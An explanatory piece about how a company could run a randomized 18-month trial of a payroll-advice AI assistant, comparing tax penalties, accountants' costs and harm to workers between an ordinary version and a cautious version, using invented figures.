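Suppose a company launches an AI assistant that advises small employers on payroll, and expects 200,000 of them to use it. The company worries that wrong advice will lead to tax penalties, most of which would arrive within 18 months. These figures are invented.

| When | What the company does |
|---|---|
| Sign-up | Asks permission to contact employers even if they leave and, separately, to link their tax records |
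| Launch | Randomly gives 20,000 employers the ordinary assistant and another 20,000 a version that tells them to consult an accountant before treating a worker as a contractor |
| Month 1 | Has payroll experts check 500 random answers |
| Months 3 and 9 | Surveys 1,000 employers from each group about penalties, accountants' fees and time saved |
| Month 18 | Surveys all 40,000, including those who have left, then tries much harder to reach a random 1,000 of those who don't answer |
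| Month 24 | Gets the total number of penalties in each group from the tax office, for employers who agreed |

If Nora had asked this assistant in March, the payroll experts could have found in April that it was giving this wrong answer. The company could then have looked for everyone who had received the answer, and written to them. Nora would have owed one month's tax instead of eight.

The groups are large because penalties are uncommon. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between penalty rates of 2% and 2.5%, the company needs answers from about 14,000 employers in each group, or 70% of the employers assigned to that group. Both groups get every new model.

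Suppose that after 18 months, 350 of 14,000 employers with the ordinary version have been penalized, compared with 280 of 14,000 with the cautious one. The difference is 0.5 percentage points, with a likely range of about 0.15 to 0.85. If all 200,000 employers used the ordinary version instead of the cautious one, about 1,000 more would be penalized, probably between 300 and 1,700.

The cautious version may cost employers more than it saves them. If the average penalty is $4,000, the cautious version saves each employer $20 on average. If it also leads them to spend an average of $30 more on accountants, the company might do better to show the warning only in difficult cases. But this calculation leaves out the workers, who may lose unemployment cover when an employer treats them as contractors. They never agreed to take part, so the company shouldn't trace them individually. A labour agency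 could count the unemployment claims refused to workers in each group of employers and give the company only the two totals.

The company could then report that the ordinary version led to about five more penalties per 1,000 employers than the cautious one over 18 months. It would add that it had followed 40,000 employers and learned what happened to 70% of them, and that it had no evidence about penalties that arrive after 18 months.
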